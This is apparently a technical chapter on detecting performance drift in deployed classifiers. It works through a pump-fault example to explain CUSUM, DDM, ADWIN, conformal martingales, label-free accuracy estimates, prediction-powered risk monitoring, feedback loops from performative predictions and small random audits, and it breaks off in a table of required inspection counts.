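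Suppose a pump classifier is wrong on 5% of inspected pumps, and the engineer wants to know if that rises to 10%. Each observation is then simply "wrong" or "right". A wrong answer is twice as likely after the change, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to the sum. A right answer is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. Six cases might go like this:

| Case | Classifier | Step | Sum |
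| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | −0.054 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | right | −0.054 | 0.639 |
| 4 | right | −0.054 | 0.585 |
| 5 | wrong | +0.693 | 1.278 |
| 6 | right | −0.054 | 1.224 |

About 13 right answers cancel one wrong one. The floor at zero keeps earlier cases from delaying detection. Without it, 1,000 cases at the old error rate would pull the sum down to about −17, and after a change the sum would have to climb back to zero before it could approach the threshold.

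A threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least eʰ, a result that *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) traces to the statistician Gary Lorden. To average at least 10,000 cases between false alarms, the engineer sets h = ln(10,000) = 9.21. Once the error rate is 10%, the average step is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.02065, so the sum takes about 9.21/0.02065 = 446 labelled cases to reach the threshold. If mechanics inspect 100 pumps a month, detection takes about four and a half months, plus the wait for the last label. Over those 446 cases, the classifier makes about 22 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate.

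The guarantee is very loose here. The average delay is nearer 410 cases, and the average run length is close to 800,000, after allowing for the floor at zero and the sum's last jump past the threshold. An engineer who sets the threshold by simulation could lower it to about 4.9, which would give an average run length of about 10,000 and cut the delay to about 200 cases.

The engineer also has to choose in advance what change to look for. With the steps above, the sum rises on average only if the error rate exceeds 7.2%. If errors rise from 5% to 7% and stay there, the average step is still slightly negative, and the monitor will raise an alarm only when errors happen to cluster. Setting p₁ closer to 5% would help, but the monitor would then respond more slowly to large changes.

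The recursion works on any observations for which someone can write down p₀ and p₁, including errors, unlabelled readings and a digital twin's residuals.

### What a shorter delay costs

In 1971 Lorden asked how fast any detector could be, given its average run length. He measured delay pessimistically. As *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) explains, his measure is the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful possible run of earlier observations. For a large average run length γ, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

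ln(γ) / D

Here D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) over cases after the change. It is the average step of the CUSUM, 0.02065 in the pump example. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: each case supplies D units of evidence on average, and the false-alarm requirement forces the detector to collect ln(γ) units before it stops. CUSUM reaches this limit. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, but only when the cases are independent and both distributions are known.

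Because γ enters through its logarithm, fewer false alarms come cheaply. Making the average run length ten times longer costs ln(10)/0.02065, or about 111 more cases of delay. Small changes are what cost so much, since D shrinks roughly with the square of the change:

| Error rate rises from 5% to | D | ln(10,000)/D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.140 | 66 cases |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 446 cases |
| 7% | 0.0038 | about 2,450 cases |
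| 6% | 0.0010 | about 9,300 cases |

Lorden's formula describes the limit of very rare false alarms, so it overstates the delays at the bottom of the table. Even so, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 6%, with its threshold tuned to an average run length of exactly 10,000, would need about 1,650 cases to detect it. At 100 inspections a month, the factory would wait more than a year to learn of a one-point loss of accuracy.

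No detector using the same right-or-wrong record can avoid this, but one using a richer record might. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies CUSUM to text as a language model generates it, using 33 measurements for each token (a word or piece of a word). The estimated D is about 3.5, so each observation provides about 170 times as much evidence as one from the pump classifier's error record. With γ = 100, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens, but a limiting formula is only a rough guide for such a short delay. For the pumps, an engineer might record how confident the classifier was in each wrong answer, as well as the error itself. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that compressing observations into a single score can reduce D but never increase it.

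### Detectors that find their own baseline

CUSUM needs an old error rate and a new one. Two popular detectors need neither.

The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, was according to *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (2021) the first to define separate levels for a warning and an alarm. It works on the stream of right and wrong answers:

1. After n cases since the last reset, compute the error rate p and its standard error s = √(p(1−p)/n).
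2. Store the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, issue a warning and begin saving the incoming cases.
4. If it reaches p_min + 3·s_min, raise an alarm, train a new model on the saved cases and reset everything.

DDM needs almost no memory, but p is an average over every case since the last reset, so DDM is slow to detect a change after a long stable period. Suppose the error rate doubles from 5% to 10% and errors arrive at exactly their average rate. DDM then needs about 400 more cases to raise an alarm if the change follows 1,000 cases at the 5% rate, and about 960 if it follows 10,000. The three-standard-error limit also doesn't guarantee any particular average run length, because DDM repeats its test at every case.

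*ADWIN* (adaptive windowing), from Bifet and Gavaldà in 2007, forgets old cases instead. As *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) describes it, ADWIN keeps recent prediction errors in a window that can grow, and tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ too much, it signals drift and throws the older part away. In the simplest version, with n₀ older cases, n₁ newer ones and n in all, "too much" means a gap larger than

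√( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) )

where δ is a confidence setting. The n inside the logarithm makes some allowance for testing many splits. With δ = 0.05, 10,000 older cases and 5,000 newer ones, the gap must exceed 4.6 percentage points. With 2,000 in each part it must exceed 8 points, so a rise from 5% to 10% would usually pass unnoticed. Working versions use the variance of the errors to set a tighter limit when errors are rare, and they store summaries of blocks of cases so that a long window takes up little memory.

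In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three detectors on an artificial stream with gradual drift, monitoring the errors of three models. The models were naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive version of that tree, which replaces branches when they stop working.

| Monitored model | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Average delay | Drifts missed |
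| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
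| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

DDM's false-alarm rate rose from one in 238,456 cases to one in 1,408 when only the monitored model changed, so a rate from someone else's benchmark is a poor guide to what a detector will do on one's own model. DDM's short delay on the adaptive tree was measured only on the drifts it caught, which were a fifth of the total.

For their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues used a single simple model as the observer and ran ten detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN was the best at finding true drifts but prone to false alarms, while DDM was more conservative and slower. No detector was best on every measure, and they generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The scoring may overstate the difference between gradual and abrupt drift because it uses fixed windows, like those of Cerqueira and colleagues, so a detector that notices a slow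 change late is marked down for both a miss and a false alarm. All the detectors also ran at their default settings, which an engineer with a particular limit on false alarms would change.

Detectors that follow the overall error rate can also react to label shift alone. In the bad-bearings example, the classifier's error rate rose from 12% to 14% only because faulty pumps became more common. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) avoids this by tracking two rates separately: the share of faulty pumps that the classifier flags and the share of healthy pumps that it passes. Each rate is updated only when a pump of that kind arrives. In the paper's tests on artificial and real streams, label shift caused extra false alarms with detectors based on the error rate but not with this method. Whether those alarms count as false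 depends on the user, because the classifier is making more mistakes but retraining it may not help. When faults are rare, the method has few faulty pumps from which to detect a fall in the first rate.

### Betting that something has changed

A *conformal test martingale* needs no model of the data before or after the change. It first scores how strange each case is, for example by the gap between a predicted temperature and the measured one. The *conformal p-value* of a new case is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. A p-value of 0.02 means the case is among the strangest 2%. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

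A gambler can test the claim that nothing has changed by betting against it. She starts with 1 unit of money, and each case multiplies it by 1.5 − p. A strange case with p = 0.05 multiplies her money by 1.45, and an ordinary one with p = 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. When p is spread evenly, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so she can't expect to gain. If she becomes rich, that is evidence that something has changed.

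By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. If she had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, she could stop there and expect to end with more than 1, which a fair game rules out. A monitor that raises an alarm when the bettor's total reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often anyone checks it.

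The same bet is slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. During that period, her average money stays at 1 only because of rare lucky runs, and her typical fortune shrinks by about 4.5% with each case. Suppose a change then makes cases strange enough that p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If she had 1 unit at that point, she would reach 100 in about 21 cases. But after 1,000 quiet cases she typically has e⁻⁴⁵ units, and needs about 210 more cases to get back to 1. After 10,000 quiet cases, getting back to 1 takes about 2,100.

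Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this happens with standard conformal martingales too. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of the length of the quiet period. They fix this by starting a new bet at every case and combining all the bets. If the starting stakes add up to no more than 1, the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm still holds. If every bet starts with a stake of 1, the guarantee is on the average run length instead. In their theory, which uses a score learned from the data, the delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period or of the average run length, which is the best possible rate. They also ran a simpler simulation with a fixed score, in which the mean of a normal distribution jumped by 1.2 standard deviations. The restarted version detected the latest changes about 350 times as fast as the standard one, judged by the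 median of 50 streams.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce needless alarms. A standard martingale reacts to any change, even a harmless one in the mix of inputs. WATCH runs two martingales: one uses only the inputs, and the main one also uses labels. When the first detects a change, WATCH starts to reweight the reference cases so that their inputs resemble the new ones, and the main martingale continues with the reweighted p-values. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work.

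Prinster and colleagues tested this on US medical-spending data with 3,000 test cases and a mild change in the inputs after the 500th. The model's prediction intervals still covered the true value at least 90% of the time, and the weighted martingale raised no alarm, but the standard one did. On small photographs with altered brightness, averaged over five runs, WATCH raised no alarm for two milder mixtures of altered and clean images but did for the most severe.

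They then introduced concept drift in three datasets and measured the average delay over 200 runs. The rival methods, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, monitor how often the prediction intervals miss the true value. One pair of methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the other pair had an average run length of 20,000 cases.

| Dataset | WATCH (1% ever) | Rival (1% ever) | WATCH (run length) | Rival (run length) |
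| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH detected changes three to nearly five times as fast as the rival methods, but under the looser one it was clearly faster on only one dataset. Unweighted martingales were as fast as weighted ones in every comparison, so weighting avoids needless alarms but does not speed up detection. The rival methods also test only whether the intervals have got worse, and they need extra data to do so. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses that narrower question with fewer labels, as the next section explains.

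Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory. In earlier versions, they claimed that weighted p-values are always independent if only the assumed kind of change occurs, but a counterexample with three observations disproved this. The corrected theorem needs an extra condition, which holds in the setting they tested. The guarantee also assumes accurate weights, so WATCH may raise an alarm only because it estimated them badly.

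### Slow drift, correlated readings and seasons

A monitor with an adaptive baseline can miss a slow decline because the baseline shifts along with the error rate. Suppose a monitor compares the current error rate with a fading average of past errors that has a memory of 500 cases, and the error rate rises by one percentage point every 1,000 cases. Prati and de Faria's formula puts the average's lag behind the true rate at about 499 cases, or half a percentage point. The drift alone will therefore never trigger an alarm set at a gap of two points, even though the error rate rises from 5% to 15% over 10,000 cases.

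Conformal p-values have a similar weakness if every new case is added to the reference set. Once the cases from after a change outnumber the older ones, they no longer look unusual, so a monitor that misses the change early on may never detect it. Resetting a detector after each alarm also moves the baseline. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* that many applications assume someone can halt the system and restart the detector on data known to be normal, which is impractical for a machine that runs continuously. The simplest protection is to also compare current performance with performance at acceptance, and to keep that baseline fixed.

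Correlated readings instead cause false alarms. The CUSUM guarantee assumes independent cases. If each inspection enters the database five times, the sum counts the same evidence five times. With the threshold at 9.21, the average run length then falls from about 800,000 records to about 1,500, far below the guaranteed 10,000. The near-duplicate pump readings described earlier have much the same effect. Conformal martingales are vulnerable too, because a run of hot days produces a run of small p-values, which makes the martingale grow. The resulting alarm correctly indicates that the cases are not exchangeable, but the pumps may be working normally.

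Dependence over time is hard to avoid, since *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) proves that any stream with concept drift has it. Averaging each pump's readings first helps here too, as does setting the threshold by simulation if the simulated stream has realistic correlations. Prati and de Faria set their threshold so that 5% of whole runs on an unchanging stream produce a false alarm, but they simulated independent arrivals. They measured how much correlation inflates the variance in real streams but did not correct for it in the detector.

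Correlation between neighbouring cases can also make a bad detector look good. Researchers often judge detectors by how accurate a model becomes if it retrains after every alarm. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) reports that on real data about electricity prices and forest cover, detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher accuracy. Neighbouring cases in these streams tend to have the same label, so a model that keeps restarting does well by learning whichever label is current. An earlier study by Bifet and others found that "blind" detection, which does not use the data, gave the highest accuracy.

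Seasonal variation is a regular form of the same dependence. Suppose the pump classifier is wrong on 5% of pumps for most of the year and on 7% every summer. The CUSUM designed for a rise to 10% has an average step just below zero in summer, and its average run length at that error rate is only about 3,500 cases. ADWIN may have dropped last July's data from its window by the following July.

The engineer can compare each month with the same month in earlier years, or model the expected seasonal pattern and monitor departures from it. Either approach needs several years of records from before any drift, which a newly built factory doesn't have. With only one past July for comparison, the engineer can't tell whether this July's extra errors come from unusually hot weather or from a failing cooling system.

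## Estimating whether accuracy has fallen when labels are scarce

With 100 inspections a month, the detectors in the previous section can take months to flag a doubling in a pump classifier's error rate. The factory collects thousands of unlabelled readings in that time and could try to estimate accuracy from those instead.

### What unlabelled readings cannot show

Take a better classifier, one that is right about 95% of pumps. It is equally accurate in a middle band of vibration that holds 30% of all readings. The factory now revises its inspection rule, and the new rule reverses the correct answer for every pump in that band. Pumps that mechanics used to pass now need maintenance, and the few that they used to repair don't. Real revisions are rarely this tidy, but the arithmetic is simple. Inside the band, the classifier is now right only where it used to be wrong, which is 5% of the time:

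0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 5% = 68%

The temperatures, the vibrations, and the classifier's answers and its confidence in them have not changed. Any accuracy estimate based only on these must be the same before and after the revision, so it must be wrong at least once.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove when accuracy can be determined without new labels. Suppose an analyst knows the exact old joint distribution of readings and labels, and the exact new distribution of readings. The analyst can then determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy if and only if the analyst's assumptions about the change leave only one possible new P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the readings. No method can therefore work for every kind of change.

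Either of two common assumptions narrows the possible accuracies to one. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so the analyst can reweight old labelled cases to match the new readings. In the rush of orders, high readings rose from 20% to 40% of the total and normal ones fell from 80% to 60%. Each old high reading therefore counts 0.40/0.20 = 2 times and each normal one 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 times. The reweighted accuracy is 81%, which matches the true accuracy. This method requires the new readings to lie within the range of the old ones, since an analyst can't reweight cases that never occurred. Under label shift, the analyst reweights the old cases by their true label. The bad bearings doubled the share of faulty pumps, so each old faulty pump counts twice and each healthy one 0.81 times.

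An engineer can't tell from the readings which assumption is right. With the bad bearings, 30.5% of readings were high. An engineer who assumes covariate shift would conclude that 22% of pumps are faulty and that accuracy is 84.3%. One who assumes label shift would conclude, correctly, that 32% are faulty and that accuracy is 85.5%. The gap in accuracy is small, but a factory that assumed covariate shift would order far too few bearings. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example from two overlapping bell curves and show that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier.

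### Estimates from the model's own confidence

*Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE) uses no new labels. It requires the classifier's outputs to be *calibrated* probabilities. For example, 60% of the pumps given a 60% chance of needing maintenance must actually need it.

1. Calibrate the classifier's outputs on labelled reference data.
2. For each new case, take the probability that the classifier's answer is right. If it puts the chance of a fault at 5% and passes the pump, that probability is 95%.
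3. Average these probabilities over all the new cases.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that this works separately for each predicted answer. If the scores are calibrated to current data, the average score of the flagged pumps equals the share of them that the classifier flagged correctly. The same holds for the pumps it passed. The proof only requires averaging both sides of the definition of calibration.

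The engineer can use the same probabilities to estimate other measures. Suppose the classifier flags 100 pumps, each with a 60% chance of a fault, and passes 400, each with a 5% chance. The engineer can expect 60 correct flags, 40 false ones and 20 missed faults. The *F1-score*, which combines false flags and missed faults in one number, is 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 40 + 20) = 0.67. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses CBPE to estimate this score for objects whose true class is unknown.

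In the pump scenarios, CBPE would give these estimates:

| Scenario | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rush of orders (covariate shift) | 81% | 81% |
| Quiet month (covariate shift) | 93% | 93% |
| Bad bearings (label shift) | 84% | 86% |
| New seals (concept drift) | 88% | 80% |
| Revised inspection rule (concept drift) | 95% | 68% |

CBPE is exact in the first two rows because a high reading means what it did before, so the old calibration still holds. The new seals broke the calibration without affecting the readings. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* lists calibration and the absence of concept drift as the method's two main assumptions, and reports that preliminary experiments on other real datasets gave worse estimates when there was concept drift. The engineer can recalibrate only with recent labels, which CBPE was meant to replace.

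Calibration often fails under covariate shift too, because a neural network that is well calibrated on familiar images can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Garg and colleagues therefore propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which does not take the confidence figures at face value:

1. Run the classifier on labelled reference cases and count its errors. Say it is wrong on 120 of 1,000.
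2. Rank those cases by confidence and choose the threshold that puts 120 of them below it. Say this threshold is 0.71.
3. Count how many new cases fall below the same threshold. If 950 of 5,000 do, the estimated error rate is 19% and the estimated accuracy 81%.

Some answers above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right, but on the reference data the two groups are equal in size. ATC assumes that they stay equal, which nobody can check without labels. It tolerates confidence that is uniformly too high. After the revised inspection rule, however, the confidence scores would be unchanged, so ATC would be just as wrong as CBPE.

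Garg and colleagues compared ATC with averaging the raw confidence and with several other methods on image and text benchmarks. These are average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. "Calibrated" means that they rescaled the confidence using reference data, and the ATC figures are for a version that measures confidence by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

| Data and type of change | Average confidence, raw | Average confidence, calibrated | ATC, calibrated |
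| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificial damage | 16.5 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 18.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images, natural changes | 33.5 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 18.3 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 35.7 | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 41.7 | 29.9 | 18.3 |

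In the last two rows, the classes stay the same but include kinds of animal or object that were absent from the training data. A factory that buys pumps from a new maker would face the same kind of change, and an estimate that is typically 11 or 18 points off would be nearly useless there. Even the 4-point errors are too large for an engineer who wants to detect a 5-point fall. ATC was clearly the best of the methods tested, but an engineer can trust its estimates only for kinds of change where someone has already checked them.

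Other label-free methods also need assumptions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, infer deterioration from disagreement between models, which a later section covers. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual change by linking each new case to earlier labelled ones. The error of this estimate may grow in proportion to the time since the last labels. The method therefore also measures how much the labels of linked cases conflict, and when this uncertainty is too large, it requests labels for the cases that contribute most to it.

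### Tracking the error rate with late or few labels

Labels that arrive late still give a reliable error rate, but only for a past period. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) designed a monitor that uses these labels in batches as they arrive and responds only to harmful drift. It works with any bounded loss, such as the share of wrong answers.

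1. From labelled reference data, compute an upper bound U on the old error rate.
2. After each new label or batch, compute a lower bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times at once, so that repeated checking does no harm.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerated increase.

If each bound has, say, a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The cases need to be independent, but their distribution can keep drifting if the analyst uses a suitable lower bound.

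This guarantee makes the alarm slower to go off. In one of their simulations, 1,000 reference cases put U about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. Suppose the same margin applies to the original pump classifier, which is wrong on 12% of pumps, and the factory tolerates an increase of 5 points. The lower bound then has to exceed 19.5% before the alarm goes off. The new seals raised the error rate to 20%, well beyond the tolerance, but it takes over 20,000 labels to establish that the rate is above 19.5%. More reference data would reduce the margin. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the more a change raises the loss, the shorter the expected delay.

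As with DDM, averaging over a long stable period delays detection. If the error rate jumps to 30% after 1,000 labelled cases at 12%, the average takes over 700 more cases to pass 19.5%. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, it takes over 7,000 more. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, the same remedy as for conformal martingales. If each test has a 5% false-alarm probability, this guarantees an average run length of only 1/0.05 = 20 cases, so the engineer would have to choose a much smaller probability.

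In one experiment, they trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it damaged ones in batches of 50, allowing the error rate to rise by up to 10 percentage points. Of the kinds of damage they show, only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In another experiment, they used photographs with three strengths of fog and monitored how often a set of candidate answers failed to include the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently raised that rate by more than the 5 points allowed.

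Late labels can also distort the accuracy estimate when some outcomes are labelled sooner than others. A pump that breaks down gets its label at once, while a healthy one may wait weeks for an inspection. The first labels from any month therefore include too many failures, which makes the classifier's accuracy look different from its final value. An engineer can avoid this by waiting until all the inspections chosen for a given week are complete before adding that week's results to the test.

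When labels are few as well as late, unlabelled cases can make each one go further. In 2012, *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) estimated a classifier's performance curves from as few as 10 randomly chosen labels, by fitting an assumed statistical model to the confidence scores. Such estimates are only as good as the assumed model. Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), from Zhang and colleagues, avoids assumptions of this kind. It adds a second source of provisional labels to the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas and uses the true labels to correct them. At each step the estimated error rate is

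η × (provisional error rate on unlabelled cases) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − η × (provisional error rate on labelled cases)

where η sets how far the estimate relies on the provisional labels. Suppose mechanics inspect 100 randomly chosen pumps in a month and find that the classifier was wrong on 12. A slow diagnostic program provides provisional labels for the same pumps and for 400 others. By its labels, the classifier was wrong on 9 of the inspected pumps and on 10% of the others. With η = 1, the estimate is 10% + 12% − 9% = 13%.

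The estimate is unbiased however bad the provisional labels are, because the first and last terms cancel on average. Good provisional labels also make it more precise. If 7 of the 9 provisional errors are among the 12 real ones, the standard error falls from 3.2 points with the inspections alone to about 2.7 with the best η, which is roughly 0.55. Achieving the same reduction with inspections alone would take about 40 more of them. With η = 1, the standard error falls only to 3.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best η from earlier steps, since using the current step's data could bias the result.

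Like the original monitor, PPRM limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen level. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the provisional labels, but the inspected cases must be a random sample of current cases. If mechanics open only the pumps that worry them, the correction is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was generally 25%. In the first task, an image classifier received increasingly noisy photographs, and its true average error passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In the second task, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average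 error passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

In these two tasks, the extra data shortened the delay by 12% to 20%. For a factory with 100 inspections a month, needing 30 or 40 fewer labelled cases means the alarm comes about ten days sooner. The delay also depends on the quality of the provisional labels. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. With a poor labelling model, PPRM can be slower than using labels alone, because the combined estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1, which loosens the bound.

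Zhang and colleagues also used the image classifier's own predictions as the provisional labels. With a right-or-wrong loss, the measured error would always be zero because the labels would always match the predictions. They therefore used the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels. The alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

### Reproducing a change on labelled data

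Another option when labels are missing is to test the model on old labelled data altered to resemble the new data. It can be hard to know which change to imitate, because changes with different causes can look the same in the recorded data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops sharply, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the program that matches users to their listening records may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case users are no more likely to leave than before.

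They simulated both changes and compared two ways of estimating the F1-score. Importance weighting, the reweighting described earlier for covariate shift, treats the change as one in the population. *Optimal transport* pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, as if only the recording had changed. The figures are average errors in the estimated F1-score over 30 simulations:

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
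| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Record matching fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for the change it assumes and did worse than assuming no change at all in the other two rows. Leest and colleagues therefore treat the population and the pipeline separately. For the pumps, suppose a faulty connection loses 30% of the vibration readings and the software fills in the average, while a rush of orders makes the pumps run hotter. The engineer would:

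1. Use the pipeline's own records to find out which readings are missing.
2. Take labelled pumps from a satisfactory month, delete the vibration from a random 30% of them, and fill in the average as the software does.
3. Reweight those pumps so that their temperatures, which the fault didn't affect, match the current ones.
4. Run the classifier on the altered data and compare its answers with the known labels.

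Engineers can repeat the test with the vibration readings restored to see how much accuracy the factory would regain by fixing the connection. They can then rank repairs by how much accuracy each would recover rather than by how alarming the fault looks.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with artificial faults. When values were missing, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

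| Method | TableShift (12 datasets) | Subscriber losses | Loan defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce the fault and the population change | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The combined method usually had the lowest error on other measures and faults too. One exception was the F1-score on loan defaults, where its error was 3.39 points, compared with 2.90 for assuming no change. The comparison favours the combined method, because the main experiments assume that engineers have correctly identified every fault. When four faults occurred at once and some went unidentified, the estimates got worse, but identifying even one fault was on average enough to beat importance weighting.

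They also followed a subscriber model through 12 simulated weeks in which each label took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the matching of user profiles failed for many users, but fixing it would have gained little. A less conspicuous error in payment types mattered more. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening figures would have lowered the F1-score. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The team had not caused this fall with an artificial fault, and although it coincided with a near doubling in the share of users who left, its cause is unknown. The method reproduces only changes that leave a trace in the recorded variables or the pipeline's records, so it is subject to the limit that Garg and colleagues proved.

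### When a warning changes its own label

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct, even if scarce. But people act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcome later used as the label. Researchers call such predictions *performative*.

Suppose the factory stops opening pumps to determine their condition and instead records whether each one breaks down within two months. Of 1,000 pumps, the classifier flags 200, and 120 of these would break down if left alone. At first the mechanics ignore the warnings, 60% of which prove correct. Then the mechanics start to service every flagged pump, which prevents nine breakdowns in ten. Only 12 flagged pumps now break down, so the share of warnings recorded as correct falls to 6%. Measured accuracy falls from 88% to 77% because servicing prevented 108 breakdowns, although the classifier is as good as before.

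Retraining the classifier on the new records would bring the breakdowns back. Breakdowns now follow 6% of high readings and 5% of normal ones, so the new model would learn that high readings add almost no risk and would stop flagging them.

Selective inspection causes the opposite problem. If mechanics open only flagged pumps, the record would show no decline in accuracy, because 60% of the warnings prove correct both before and after the factory fits the new seals. The mechanics would miss that the seals tripled the fault rate among pumps with normal readings.

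A mechanic can solve the first problem by recording each pump's condition before repairing it. A hospital usually can't do this. If doctors treat a patient after a warning and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered anyway. The hospital must therefore decide whether to monitor the outcomes patients actually have or those they would have had without the warning. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, argue that this choice determines how easy the result is to interpret, what assumptions are needed, and how quickly the hospital can detect a decline. They compared six monitoring procedures in simulation, combining three criteria with two sources of data, and found that the procedures behaved differently.

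One criterion is performance within particular subgroups rather than overall. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, notes that this approach requires the model's causal effect to be identifiable, meaning that it can be worked out from the available data and assumptions. An engineer could make the effect identifiable by leaving a random 20 of the 200 flagged pumps unserviced. About 12 would break down, giving an estimated breakdown rate of 60% with a standard error of 11 percentage points. That is a lot of breakdowns for so rough an estimate, and comparable harm to patients would usually be unacceptable. The review also describes CB-PDD, a method that tests whether the model itself or some outside factor caused a change in a data stream.

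### What a small random audit buys

Inspecting a few randomly chosen pumps can reveal a fall in accuracy that no number of unlabelled readings could. After the inspection rule was revised, the classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 68%. Suppose the engineer inspects 13 pumps, chosen at random regardless of the classifier's predictions, and raises an alarm if the classifier was wrong on three or more. If accuracy were still 95%, the chance of a false alarm would be 2.5%. At 68%, the chance of detecting the fall is 84%.

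Smaller falls need many more labels. The table gives the approximate number for a single test that detects the fall four times in five, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, when the engineer already knows that the old accuracy was 95%:

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Random inspections needed |
| --- | --- |
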